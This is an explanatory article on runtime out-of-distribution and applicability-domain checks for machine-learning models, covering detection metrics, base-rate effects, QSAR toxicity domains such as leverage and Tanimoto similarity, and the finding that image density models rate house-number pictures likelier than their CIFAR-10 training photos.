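# Checking at Run Time Whether an Input Lies Inside a Machine-Learning Model's Validity Domain

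## What a validity domain is and what a runtime check does

The validity domain of a machine-learning model is the set of inputs for which there is evidence that the model's predictions are reliable enough for their use. A runtime check runs with each prediction and determines whether that prediction is fit to use. Such checks are necessary because a trained model computes an output for every input in the right format. For example, an image classifier with twenty classes assigns one of them even to a picture of something else, and that label looks the same as a correct one.

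MathWorks' *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, a worked example in the documentation of the engineering software MATLAB, describes a neural network that diagnoses faults in a simulated chemical plant from 52 channels of data. Its developers trained it on normal operation and 17 kinds of fault, and it classified 99.88% of the test simulations correctly. They then ran it on 1,500 simulations of three other faults, which they had left out of the training data, and it classified every one as "fault-free". The test accuracy did not reflect this failure because the test set covered only the conditions in the training data.

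### Training distribution, operating conditions and model scope

People often confuse the validity domain with the training distribution, the operational design domain or the model scope.

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training data were drawn. Inputs drawn from it are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Developers have only a finite sample of it, so they have to estimate which inputs it covers.

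The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers specify and test a system. The term comes from driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, lists restrictions on environment, geography, time of day and road characteristics as typical contents. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has since adapted the term to single machine-learning components in aircraft.

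The model scope is the set of inputs for which a given model produces the correct output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call it purely theoretical, because determining its boundary would require knowing the correct output for every possible input.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars, which shows how these sets differ. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD because the detector was not designed for Chinese roads. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the training data barely cover it if only a handful of images contain it. The model may also misclassify a sign that is inside the ODD and well represented in the training images, because it failed to learn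 that sign. Conversely, models often give correct answers on inputs unlike their training data.

The validity domain differs from all of these because it depends on evidence. If a model is right about a kind of input nobody has tested, that input is in the model scope but outside the validity domain. The domain also depends on how the model is used. A model whose error rate is acceptable for sorting holiday photographs may have a much smaller validity domain, or none, when the same predictions are used to steer a vehicle.

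### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Inputs can depart from the training distribution in two main ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same. Familiar classes look different, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night and the brightness and contrast of pedestrians change. Under semantic shift, inputs come from classes that were absent from the training data, like the three extra faults in the chemical plant.

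This difference affects what a check should do. The model may well classify the night-time pedestrian correctly, in which case flagging the image only withholds a correct answer. But the model has no label for an unknown class, so any answer it gives for one is wrong. Many benchmarks for image classifiers therefore count only semantic shift as OOD and treat inputs with covariate shift as in-distribution, as *COOkeD* (2025) states explicitly. A detector can score well on such a benchmark by accepting dark and foggy images, so a high score is not evidence that it protects against bad weather.

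Some common scores also face a more basic objection. Developers design networks so that their outputs stay stable when lighting or position changes, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this makes the outputs poorly suited to detecting covariate shift.

### Single inputs and batches

A runtime check here means examining one input at a time, whereas drift detection tests whether a whole batch of recent inputs comes from the same distribution as the training data. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation of a software library for testing datasets, describes both, including one method that can be used for either. This method measures the distance from each new input to its nearest neighbours in the reference data. To check a single input, the software compares that distance with a threshold, typically a high percentile of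 the distances among the reference data. To detect drift, it uses a rank test to determine whether the batch's distances tend to be larger than the reference distances, and it reports drift when the p-value is below 0.05.

Neither procedure can replace the other. A few strange inputs in a large batch hardly change the batch statistic, although each could lead to a confident but wrong prediction. A camera that slowly loses focus may produce images that all pass the check individually, even though the batch as a whole has clearly shifted. A flagged input requires an immediate decision about one prediction, while drift requires an investigation and perhaps retraining.

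Neither method can detect concept drift if it uses only inputs, because the inputs keep the same distribution while the correct labels change. DataEval gives the example of a new vehicle variant that resembles an existing class but belongs in another. Detecting this requires fresh labels.

### From input to fallback

The ordinary path to a prediction runs from input to model. A runtime check adds four steps after the model, in this order: score, threshold, signal and fallback.

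Some checks can run before the model computes a prediction. Dario and colleagues place checks on operating conditions and raw input data first, followed by checks on the model's internal values or outputs. The early checks don't require running the model, so if one flags the input, the system can skip the prediction.

The score is a number that measures how suspicious the input is. Most scores belong to one of four families:

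- Similarity scores compare the input's features with those of individual training examples, or with the ranges that the training data span.
- Density scores estimate how probable the input is under a statistical model of the training data.
- Output-uncertainty scores measure how undecided the prediction itself is, for instance from the probability that a classifier assigns to its top class.
- Distance scores in representation space measure how far the input lies from the training data in the vector of numbers that an internal layer of the network computes.

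The families partly overlap. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026), a materials-science study, converts an estimated density into a distance from the training set. In that study, prediction errors grew and the model's error bars became less reliable as this distance increased. A developer needs this kind of evidence before using any score to judge validity, because a score can measure unfamiliarity well and still correlate only weakly with error.

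The check accepts or rejects an input by comparing its score with a threshold. MathWorks used the network's highest class probability as the score, so low scores were suspicious here, and tried three thresholds. The developers chose the first, 0.99, by eye, and it accepted 88.2% of the familiar test inputs and none of the 1,500 simulations of unknown faults. An optimiser chose the second, 0.9861, which accepted 92.5% of the familiar inputs and one unknown fault. The third was meant to accept 95% of familiar inputs, and in the test it accepted 94.6% of them and 30.4% of the unknown faults. Compared with the second threshold, it accepted about two more familiar inputs in every hundred but let through 455 more unknown faults. The second threshold performed well partly because the optimiser had training simulations of the same three faults. Developers seldom have examples of the unfamiliar inputs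 that a deployed model will receive, and they often set the threshold from familiar data alone, using a calibration set (labelled data held out from training for this purpose).

The signal passes the result to the rest of the system. It can be a graded value or a yes or no, such as the "validity=False" that *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) requires whenever the inputs leave the ODD.

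The fallback is what the system does when it withholds a prediction. *Out-of-Domain Detection*, a short guide from the Alan Turing Institute, lists declining to answer, redirecting the user, asking for clarification and passing the case to a specialist, as when an insurer's system sends an unusual claim to a human adjuster. None of these is enough in a moving car. Guidance from the University of York requires the vehicle to detect that its operating conditions no longer hold, and then to hand control to the driver or reach a condition of minimum risk. The check itself typically takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per query, by the Turing Institute's estimate, which is negligible for an insurance claim but may be too long for a control loop.

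### How to measure a check

To illustrate the standard measures, the table shows an invented example with 100 in-distribution and 10 OOD inputs. A higher score means an input is more suspicious. The OOD inputs all belong to classes that the model lacks, so it gets all ten wrong.

| Score | In-distribution inputs | Wrong answers among these | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
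| 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table contains 10 × 100 = 1,000 pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input. The OOD input has the higher score in 911 of them and ties in 61. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (911 + 30.5) / 1,000, or about 0.94.

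FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Accepting scores of 1 to 3 lets in 95 of the 100 in-distribution inputs and 3 of the 10 OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 30%. A detector can therefore have an AUROC that looks excellent and still miss 30% of OOD inputs at a common threshold setting.

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 in this way, but some papers reverse it. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) defines it as the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the check catches 95% of the OOD inputs. The table has only ten OOD inputs, so reaching 95% means catching all ten. That requires flagging every input that scores 2 or more, including 40 in-distribution inputs. The same scores then give an FPR95 of 40% instead of 30%, so comparing results between papers requires first checking which definition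 each one uses.

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while a deployed check uses one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, tested whether this difference changes the choice of detector. For eight of nine types of anomaly, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false-positive rate at a fixed operating point. AUROC is therefore a reasonable way to narrow down methods initially, but it cannot show an operator how a detector will perform at a particular threshold.

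Coverage and selective risk describe the system as its users meet it. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. With N inputs in total, of which the system answers n and gets e wrong:

coverage = n / N  selective risk = e / n

Without a check, the model in the table answers all 110 inputs and gets 17 wrong, an error rate of 15.5%. If the system answers only inputs with scores of 1 to 3, it answers 98 and gets 7 wrong, so coverage is 89% and selective risk is 7.1%. If it answers only those with scores of 1 and 2, coverage falls to 78% and selective risk to 3.5%. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, which *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses to compare uncertainty estimates. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the risk at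 80% and 90% coverage, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

Which flags count as false alarms depends on what the check is for. At the threshold that accepts scores of 1 to 3, the check flags five in-distribution inputs. All five are false alarms if the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs, but only two are if the aim is to prevent wrong answers, because the model would have got the other three wrong.

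### Rare inputs and the choice of threshold

Nearly one in eleven inputs in the table is OOD. In operation the share may be far smaller, which would make a flag less likely to be correct. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD, and its check flags 80% of the OOD inputs and 5% of the rest. The check raises 800 correct flags and 49,950 false alarms (5% of 999,000), so about 1.6% of its 50,750 flags are correct. It also misses 200 OOD inputs.

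The calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to alerts about people. If π is the share of OOD inputs, s the share of them that the check flags and q the share of other inputs that it flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

People tend to neglect π and assume that a flag from an accurate detector is probably right. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) describes this base-rate fallacy in systems that look for rare structural damage. The usual metrics, AUROC and FPR95, don't correct for it because they don't take π into account. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) makes the general point that the share of correct flags depends on how common the target is, which summaries based on the ROC curve don't reflect.

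Test sets can make this problem even harder to see. The experiments in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* used one OOD input for every five in-distribution ones. At that ratio, 76% of the same check's flags would be correct, compared with 1.6% for the million inputs above.

The formula also shows that the share of correct flags can rise substantially only if the false-alarm rate falls. Even if the check caught all 1,000 OOD inputs, only 2% of its flags would be correct if it still flagged 5% of the other inputs. To make half of the flags correct at the original detection rate, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.08%. FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs and therefore flags the other 5%. This threshold is convenient for comparing methods but is a poor default for a system in which OOD inputs are rare.

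Whether it is acceptable for only 1.6% of flags to be correct depends on the fallback. There are about 62 false alarms for each correct flag. If every OOD input would have led to a wrong answer and the fallback prevents the harm, acting on the flags is worthwhile when a wrong answer is more than 62 times as bad as a false alarm. This is easily true when the fallback is a second, slower calculation, but much less likely when it stops a production line or calls a doctor.

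*RESCUE* (2026) did this kind of accounting for a monitor that stops and resets a robot when it appears to be failing. Failures were not rare, at about 14% of attempts, and the monitor detected 87.9% of them. But false alarms ended runs that would have succeeded, and alarms on real failures came late, so stopping helped only if the false-alarm rate stayed below 1.01%. The measured rate was 7.25%, which made the monitor worse than no intervention despite its high detection rate.

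A developer who sets a threshold therefore needs to estimate how often OOD inputs will occur, how serious a missed one would be, and how many flags the fallback can handle. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing the result into the specification as a false-positive rate at a stated detection rate, instead of a general requirement for a "robust" detector. The frequency estimate is usually the least reliable, because nobody has yet collected the inputs it describes. It is safer to calculate the share of correct flags for several plausible values of π than for one.

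## Toxicity models in chemistry: similarity and leverage

In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed that a model used to regulate chemicals should have a stated validity domain. Chemists call this the applicability domain and have developed several simple ways to compute it.

QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) models predict a molecule's activity or toxicity from its structure. Seal, Mahale and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* that drug developers use these models to screen out risky compounds before synthesising or testing them. Many QSAR models work from descriptors, which are numbers computed from the structure, such as molecular weight or the number of rings. Seal and colleagues warn that training data from a narrow range of chemistry lead to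 a narrow applicability domain.

### What regulators ask for

Under the 2004 principles, a QSAR model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictivity, and a mechanistic interpretation if possible. OECD's current guidance, the *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), builds on these principles and describes the domain as the range of chemical structures and responses over which the model predicts with a given reliability. "Responses" are values of the predicted property, so a molecule can also fall outside the domain if its predicted value is higher than any in the training data.

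The domain requirement exists because even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions for some substances. The domain is also needed to interpret the accuracy figures, since developers are supposed to measure performance inside the domain they have defined. A developer can generally raise the reported accuracy by narrowing the domain, but the model then covers fewer substances.

The framework adds four principles for single predictions: the input must be correct, the substance must lie within the domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the outcome must suit the regulatory purpose. It calls for enough detail about the domain that an assessor can determine whether a given substance lies inside it, but it doesn't prescribe a method for computing the domain. If software reports the result of this check automatically, the assessor should be able to verify it independently.

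When a substance is clearly outside the domain, assessors should disregard the prediction unless there is a valid justification, for example that no laboratory test is technically possible and the regulator still needs a number. Near the boundary, the decision depends on further evidence, including how well the model predicts similar substances. The OECD's second edition, published in 2024, adds a format for reporting results that combine several predictions.

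*COM guidance statement (G11)* (2026), from Britain's expert Committee on Mutagenicity, describes how regulators handle out-of-domain predictions about chemicals that may damage DNA. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, such predictions are normally hard to justify. For impurities in medicines, the international guideline ICH M7 calls for two complementary models, one built on expert rules and one on statistics. If either returns "out of domain", the company needs an additional assessment before it can class the impurity as non-mutagenic.

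The usual fallback is expert review, in which a toxicologist looks for groups of atoms known to react with DNA and examines test results for similar molecules. The company can also run another model or test the impurity itself. Treating every out-of-domain result as positive would be more cautious, but the Committee notes that this could add unnecessary cost and delay. It cites Jayesekara and colleagues (2021), who found that expert review overturned 75% of out-of-domain calls. This is evidence that reviewers can often reach a usable conclusion about a flagged result, but it doesn't show how many of those conclusions were right.

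### Descriptor ranges

The simplest domain check records the lowest and highest value of each descriptor in the training data. It accepts a new molecule if all its descriptors fall within these ranges. The accepted region is a rectangle for two descriptors and a higher-dimensional box for more, so chemists call the method a bounding box.

Checking each descriptor's range separately fails when descriptors are correlated. Suppose the training molecules weigh between 150 and 500 daltons and contain between 10 and 36 non-hydrogen atoms. The check accepts pentabromophenol, a small ring carrying five heavy bromine atoms, because it weighs 489 daltons and has 12 non-hydrogen atoms. But weight normally rises with the number of atoms, and a typical drug-like molecule with 12 of them weighs about 160 daltons. The training data therefore occupy a narrow diagonal band in the box defined by the two ranges.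 The corners of the box are empty, so the training set may contain nothing similar to pentabromophenol.

One remedy is to rotate the axes to follow the directions in which the training data vary most, then draw the box. Another is to use the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every training molecule. Both remove much of the empty space at the corners, but neither detects a gap in the middle of the data.

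### Tanimoto similarity

Chemists can also compare structures directly through a molecular fingerprint, a list of bits that typically indicate which structural fragments a molecule contains. Tanimoto similarity is the number of fragments that two molecules share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. If the molecules have a and b fragments and share c, then:

T = c / (a + b − c)

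Here is a fingerprint with six fragments for three common drugs:

| Molecule | Aromatic ring | Carboxylic acid | Ester | Phenol group | Amide | Chlorine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salicylic acid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paracetamol | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Aspirin and salicylic acid share two fragments, so T = 2 / (3 + 3 − 2) = 0.5. Aspirin and paracetamol share only the ring, which gives 1 / (3 + 3 − 1) = 0.2. Shared absences, such as the lack of chlorine in all three, don't count. If salicylic acid and paracetamol were the whole training set, aspirin's highest similarity would be 0.5. A check would accept aspirin with a minimum of 0.4 but reject it with a minimum of 0.6.

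Real fingerprints are much longer, often 2,048 bits. For many of them, an algorithm enumerates the surroundings of each atom instead of checking a fixed list of fragments. It assigns each pattern to a bit, and unrelated patterns sometimes share the same bit. Adamczyk and Staniszewski (2026), in *scikit-fingerprints*, stress that molecular similarity depends on the choice of fingerprint and that nobody can know the best one for a task in advance. A threshold chosen for one fingerprint therefore doesn't carry over to another.

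### Distance to the nearest training molecules

With numerical descriptors, a check can measure how far a new molecule lies from its k nearest neighbours in the training set. Developers first put the descriptors on a common scale, because otherwise a difference of 100 daltons in weight would swamp a difference of one ring. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, use k = 5 and compute several versions of the score. Two of them, for a new molecule x with neighbours x₁ to xₖ, are:

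mean distance: γ = (1/k) Σ ‖x − xᵢ‖

length of the mean vector: δ = ‖(1/k) Σ (x − xᵢ)‖

The second score, δ, reflects whether the neighbours surround the molecule. With a single descriptor and k = 2, a new molecule with the value 5 and neighbours at 4 and 6 has a mean distance of 1, but the differences cancel, so δ is 0. If the neighbours are at 5.5 and 6.5, the mean distance is still 1, but both values are above 5, so δ is also 1 and the model has to extrapolate beyond its nearest data.

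The threshold is usually a high percentile of the training molecules' scores, calculated with each molecule excluded from its own list of neighbours. A single threshold suits data of even density, but if some regions are much sparser than others, it will flag ordinary molecules in the sparse regions and accept unusual ones close to a dense cluster.

### Leverage and its warning limit

Leverage comes from linear regression. It measures how far a molecule lies from the centre of the training data, taking account of how the descriptors vary together:

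h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is a table with one row per training molecule and one column per descriptor, and x holds the new molecule's descriptors. XᵀX summarises how much the descriptors vary and how strongly they correlate. The formula uses the inverse of XᵀX, so it gives more weight to departures in directions where the training molecules vary little.

This solves the problem with correlated descriptors. Suppose there are 100 training molecules and two descriptors, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.95. For two descriptors the formula becomes:

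h = (x₁² − 2r·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (n(1 − r²))

A molecule at (2, 2) follows the correlation and has a leverage of 0.4 / 9.75 = 0.04. A molecule at (2, −2) has a leverage of 15.6 / 9.75 = 1.6, which is 39 times as high, although its straight-line distance from the centre is the same. A bounding box that extends at least two standard deviations each way would accept both molecules.

The warning limit is conventionally three times the average leverage of the training molecules. Their leverages add up to the number of columns in X, so with p descriptors the average is p/n and the limit is 3p/n. A regression normally also has an intercept, which adds a column of ones to X and raises the limit to 3(p + 1)/n, the more common form. The factor of three doesn't correspond to any particular error rate.

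Amin, Kar and Piotto (2026), in *KidneyTox_v1.0 enables explainable artificial intelligence prediction of nephrotoxicity in small molecules*, apply this method to a web tool that predicts whether a drug damages the kidneys. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 452 molecules with 10 descriptors and tested it on another 113. Their reported limit is 0.066, which matches 3 × 10 / 452. The common form would give 3 × 11 / 452 = 0.073. The choice makes no difference here, because all four test molecules above the lower limit are also above the higher one. Amin and colleagues identify them by number and structure:

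| Compound | Leverage | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.229 | Nitrogen-rich system of fused aromatic rings |
| 119 | 0.187 | Very small, highly polar carboxylate |
| 171 | 0.101 | Compact nitrogen–carbon–carbon–sulphur fragment |
| 352 | 0.101 | Large, complex peptide-like boronic acid |

Compound 119 has a molecular weight of 59.04, which is the lowest in the data set and matches the acetate ion. It is a plausible outlier for a model trained mostly on medium-sized drugs.

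For each new molecule, the tool shows "Within AD" in green or "Outside AD" in red, along with the most similar molecule in the data set by Tanimoto similarity. Amin and colleagues take the green label to indicate a reliable prediction, but at least 14 of the 109 test molecules that received it were misclassified, or about 13%. The model misclassified 18 of the 113 test molecules, an accuracy of 84.1%, and only four of the 113 were labelled "Outside AD". The true error rate is probably higher, because they selected the best of 50 random splits of the data. On ten alternative splits, accuracy ranged from 67.3% to 79.6%.

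Another weakness of leverage is that it treats the training data as a single cloud with one centre. If the training molecules form two separate clusters, a molecule in the empty space between them gets a low leverage. Nearest-neighbour distance would flag that molecule, as would kernel density estimation, which estimates how densely the training data fill each region. A random forest doesn't use the regression equation behind leverage, so for a forest the score measures only where a molecule lies in descriptor space, not how the model behaves there.

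### Odor-Sight: distance inside the model

A check can instead measure distance in the representation that the model has learned. *Odor-Sight* (Sobral, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that predicts whether a molecule has a smell. The model doesn't predict toxicity, but its developers followed the same OECD guidelines and measured how often it was wrong inside and outside its validity domain.

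Odor-Sight uses a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as a set of atoms connected by bonds. Each atom starts with a vector of basic properties, such as its element and charge. At every layer the network updates this vector with information from the neighbouring atoms, so after three layers it describes the atom's surroundings up to three bonds away. The network then pools the atom vectors into a single vector for the whole molecule and computes the prediction from it.

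For each atom in a new molecule, the check computes the mean distance from the atom's layer 3 vector to the five nearest vectors among 25,000 atoms sampled from the training set. The molecule's novelty score is the highest of these means, so one unusual part can flag the whole molecule. Sobral and colleagues set the threshold at 5.296, the 95th percentile of the scores for training molecules, with each molecule's own atoms left out of the comparison.

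They then tested the check on 420 held-out molecules:

| | Molecules | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 380 | 35 | 9.2% |
| Outside the domain | 40 | 6 | 15.0% |
| All | 420 | 41 | 9.8% |

The error rate outside the domain is 1.63 times the rate inside, but this estimate is based on only six errors among 40 flagged molecules. If the flagged molecules had the same true error rate as the accepted ones, six or more errors would still occur about 16% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the outside rate runs from roughly 7% to 29%. Even if the difference is real, withholding the flagged predictions at this threshold reduces coverage to 90.5% and lowers the error rate only slightly, from 9.8% to 9.2%, since 35 of the 41 errors lie inside the domain.

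The threshold also flagged 9.5% of the test molecules, almost twice the 5% that a 95th percentile implies, although the test set was a random sample of the same data. This may be because the network had been fitted to the training molecules, which made them less likely to be flagged than new ones. Setting the threshold on a separate calibration set would avoid this.

The score contains more information than the yes-or-no flag. When Sobral and colleagues used the score to separate misclassified from correctly classified test molecules, the AUROC was 0.738. When they computed the score at the final pooled layer instead, the AUROC fell to 0.51, about chance.

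They conclude that the intermediate representation contains the structural information needed to detect novelty, but the pooled output does not. The way such networks work suggests two reasons. First, pooling dilutes local features. If one atom in a 20-atom molecule has a novelty of 10 and the others have 2, the maximum is 10 but the average is only 2.4, close to that of an ordinary molecule. Second, training rewards the final layers for separating odorous from odourless molecules, so they can discard structural detail that doesn't help. Two very different odourless molecules may then end up close together. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a developer has to test which layer to use.

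Sobral and colleagues argue that a domain based on the model's own representation removes the mismatch between chemical similarity and what the model can handle. Their example is the cancer drug imatinib. Its fingerprint is unlike any in the training set, but its individual atoms have familiar surroundings, so the check accepts it, and the model's prediction is correct. Imatinib was one of six molecules the developers chose because they were structurally distant from fragrances. The check also accepted glucose, sucrose and the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, and flagged only glutathione and sildenafil. One correct prediction on imatinib is weak evidence for the general claim, and the 35 errors inside the domain suggest that much of the mismatch remains.

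### Software that includes these checks

Developers no longer need to program these methods themselves. Version 2.0 of scikit-fingerprints, an open-source Python library, contains 11 domain checks, including bounding boxes, convex hulls, nearest-neighbour distance and leverage. Adamczyk and Staniszewski built the library on RDKit, a widely used toolkit that they say has no such checks.

Phan, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *ProQSAR*, observe that QSAR software commonly treats domain checks and uncertainty estimates as optional add-ons, which undermines users' trust and complicates regulatory assessment. Their package saves the fitted check in the same file as the model and its data-processing steps, so each prediction can carry a flag showing whether the molecule is inside the domain. Users can choose nearest-neighbour distance, a comparison of the density around a molecule with the density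 around its neighbours, or a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data. The package also offers conformal prediction, which returns a range or a set of labels designed to contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

### How far the domain predicts accuracy

Khurshid and colleagues compared eight methods on seven regression models and five public data sets covering subjects such as house prices, wine quality and building energy efficiency. Their practical interest was a model at the drug company GSK that predicts vaccine yield from fermenter sensors. For each method, they checked whether test points with higher scores also had larger prediction errors.

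Khurshid and colleagues distinguish scores that use only the input, such as leverage and neighbour distance, from scores that also use the model, which they consider more powerful. One example of the second kind is the standard deviation of the predictions from an ensemble, a group of models trained on different samples of the data. If the models disagree about an input, at least some of them must be wrong. The best results came from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value and can therefore produce different predictions for the same input. Khurshid and colleagues had proposed this method themselves, so the ranking needs independent confirmation, and none of the data sets concerned toxicity.

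More generally, they argue that domain scores correlate with accuracy only on average. Inputs scoring 0.1 to 0.3 should have smaller errors as a group than inputs scoring 0.6 to 0.7, but an individual input in the first group can still have a larger error than one in the second.

A larger chemical test shows how strong the average effect can be. *LogPpred* (Piazza, Sortino and colleagues, 2026) models lipophilicity, a molecule's tendency to dissolve in fat instead of water. The scale is logarithmic, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The model's domain score combines overall similarity to the training set, shared substructures, agreement between the prediction and the measured values of similar molecules, and the model's accuracy on similar test molecules.

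| Test set | Molecules inside | Mean absolute error inside | Molecules outside | Mean absolute error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, from the same data | 2,224 | 0.28 | 484 | 0.60 |
| External, from a regulatory database | 342 | 0.62 | 310 | 1.08 |

In both sets the average error was much larger outside the domain. The external comparison is fairer because the score includes past accuracy on test molecules, which may account for some of the difference in the internal set. But being inside the domain doesn't guarantee a fixed level of accuracy. The average error inside the domain was 0.62 on the external set, more than twice the internal figure of about 0.28 and slightly larger than the internal error outside the domain. Developers therefore need to measure the error inside the domain again whenever the model is used on molecules from a new source.

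Activity cliffs, pairs of nearly identical molecules with very different effects, are the hardest case for all these methods. Suppose a training molecule blocks an enzyme at 10 nanomolar, and a new molecule that differs by one small group needs a thousand times that concentration. The two fingerprints share almost all their bits and the descriptors barely change, so similarity, neighbour distance and leverage all place the new molecule well inside the domain. The model will probably predict nearly the same strength for both. An ensemble may not help, since its members learned from the same neighbour and will likely make similar predictions.

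Phan and colleagues tested ProQSAR on two data sets from MoleculeACE, a benchmark for activity cliffs, and reported root-mean-square errors of 0.53 and 0.80. These figures average over accepted and flagged molecules in each test set, so they don't show whether the domain check caught any cliffs. A check is more likely to catch them if it also uses the neighbours' measured effects, as the LogPpred score does, because large differences among those effects are a sign that small structural changes matter in that region. But if the new molecule is the first known example on the other side of the cliff, its neighbours will all have similar effects, and only a laboratory test can reveal the error.

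## Image density models that rated unfamiliar pictures as likelier

The most direct runtime check uses density estimation. Developers fit a probability density, p(x), to the training inputs and flag any new input where p(x) is low. Low density means that the model saw few similar examples in training, so its prediction has little support. Christopher Bishop proposed this method for neural networks in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which examines how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of the network's output. He applied it to monitoring oil flow in multi-phase pipelines, which carry liquids and gas together.

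Images are harder to model because even a small colour picture contains thousands of numbers. By 2018 researchers had deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data. Many expected these models to detect unfamiliar images by assigning them low density.

### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiment

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this expectation. They trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects such as dogs, horses and trucks, and then computed the density of images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used three types of model:

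- Glow is a flow model. It transforms an image, through a series of reversible steps, into a vector that should follow a Gaussian distribution. It computes the image's density from that vector and from how much the steps stretch or compress the space around the image (the volume term).
- PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, which gives an approximate density.

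The table shows Glow's results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's density, divided by the number of values in the image. Lower numbers mean higher density. FashionMNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Glow trained on | Images evaluated | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
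| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test set | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random images | 15.773 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform grey image | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test set | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.833 |

The house numbers had a higher density than the photographs the model was trained on. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension amounts to about 3,300 bits per image, or a density roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted towards higher density, so the gap wasn't caused by a few outliers. A check that flagged low densities would have flagged CIFAR-10 photographs before house numbers. PixelCNN and the VAE gave the same ordering. So did Glow when Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested it on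 SVHN.

In the reverse test, a Glow model trained on SVHN assigned lower density to the unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images, as expected. A developer who had tested only this direction would have concluded that the method works.

They also ruled out several simple causes. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have removed it. Averaging the densities from five separately trained models left it almost unchanged. The gap also remained when they modified Glow to make the volume term the same for every image, although that term had looked responsible because it was much higher for SVHN.

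### Why the highest density can be far from the data

Part of the explanation is geometric and applies even to a perfect density model. Take a Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions, with independent coordinates that each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At distance r from the centre, the log density is:

log p(x) = −500 log(2π) − r²/2

The density is highest at the centre, where r = 0. r² is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so a typical sample has r² near 1,000 and r near 31.6. Its log density is 500 nats (units of natural logarithm) below the peak, which makes the density at the centre about 10²¹⁷ times as high. Samples still almost never fall near the centre, because the volume within distance r grows as r¹⁰⁰⁰, which leaves very little space there. Only about one sample in 10,000 falls within a distance of 29 from the centre.

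A check that rejects the 5% of samples with the lowest density would accept every point within about 32.8 of the centre, including the centre itself, which is unlike any sample. Similarly, the uniform grey image looks nothing like the horses or trucks in CIFAR-10, yet it had the highest density of all the images in the table.

Images of house numbers are closer to uniform grey than the photographs are. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the two data sets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixels vary less around them. In the Gaussian example, samples with a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1 would have r² near 810, so their log density would be about 95 nats higher than ordinary samples have.

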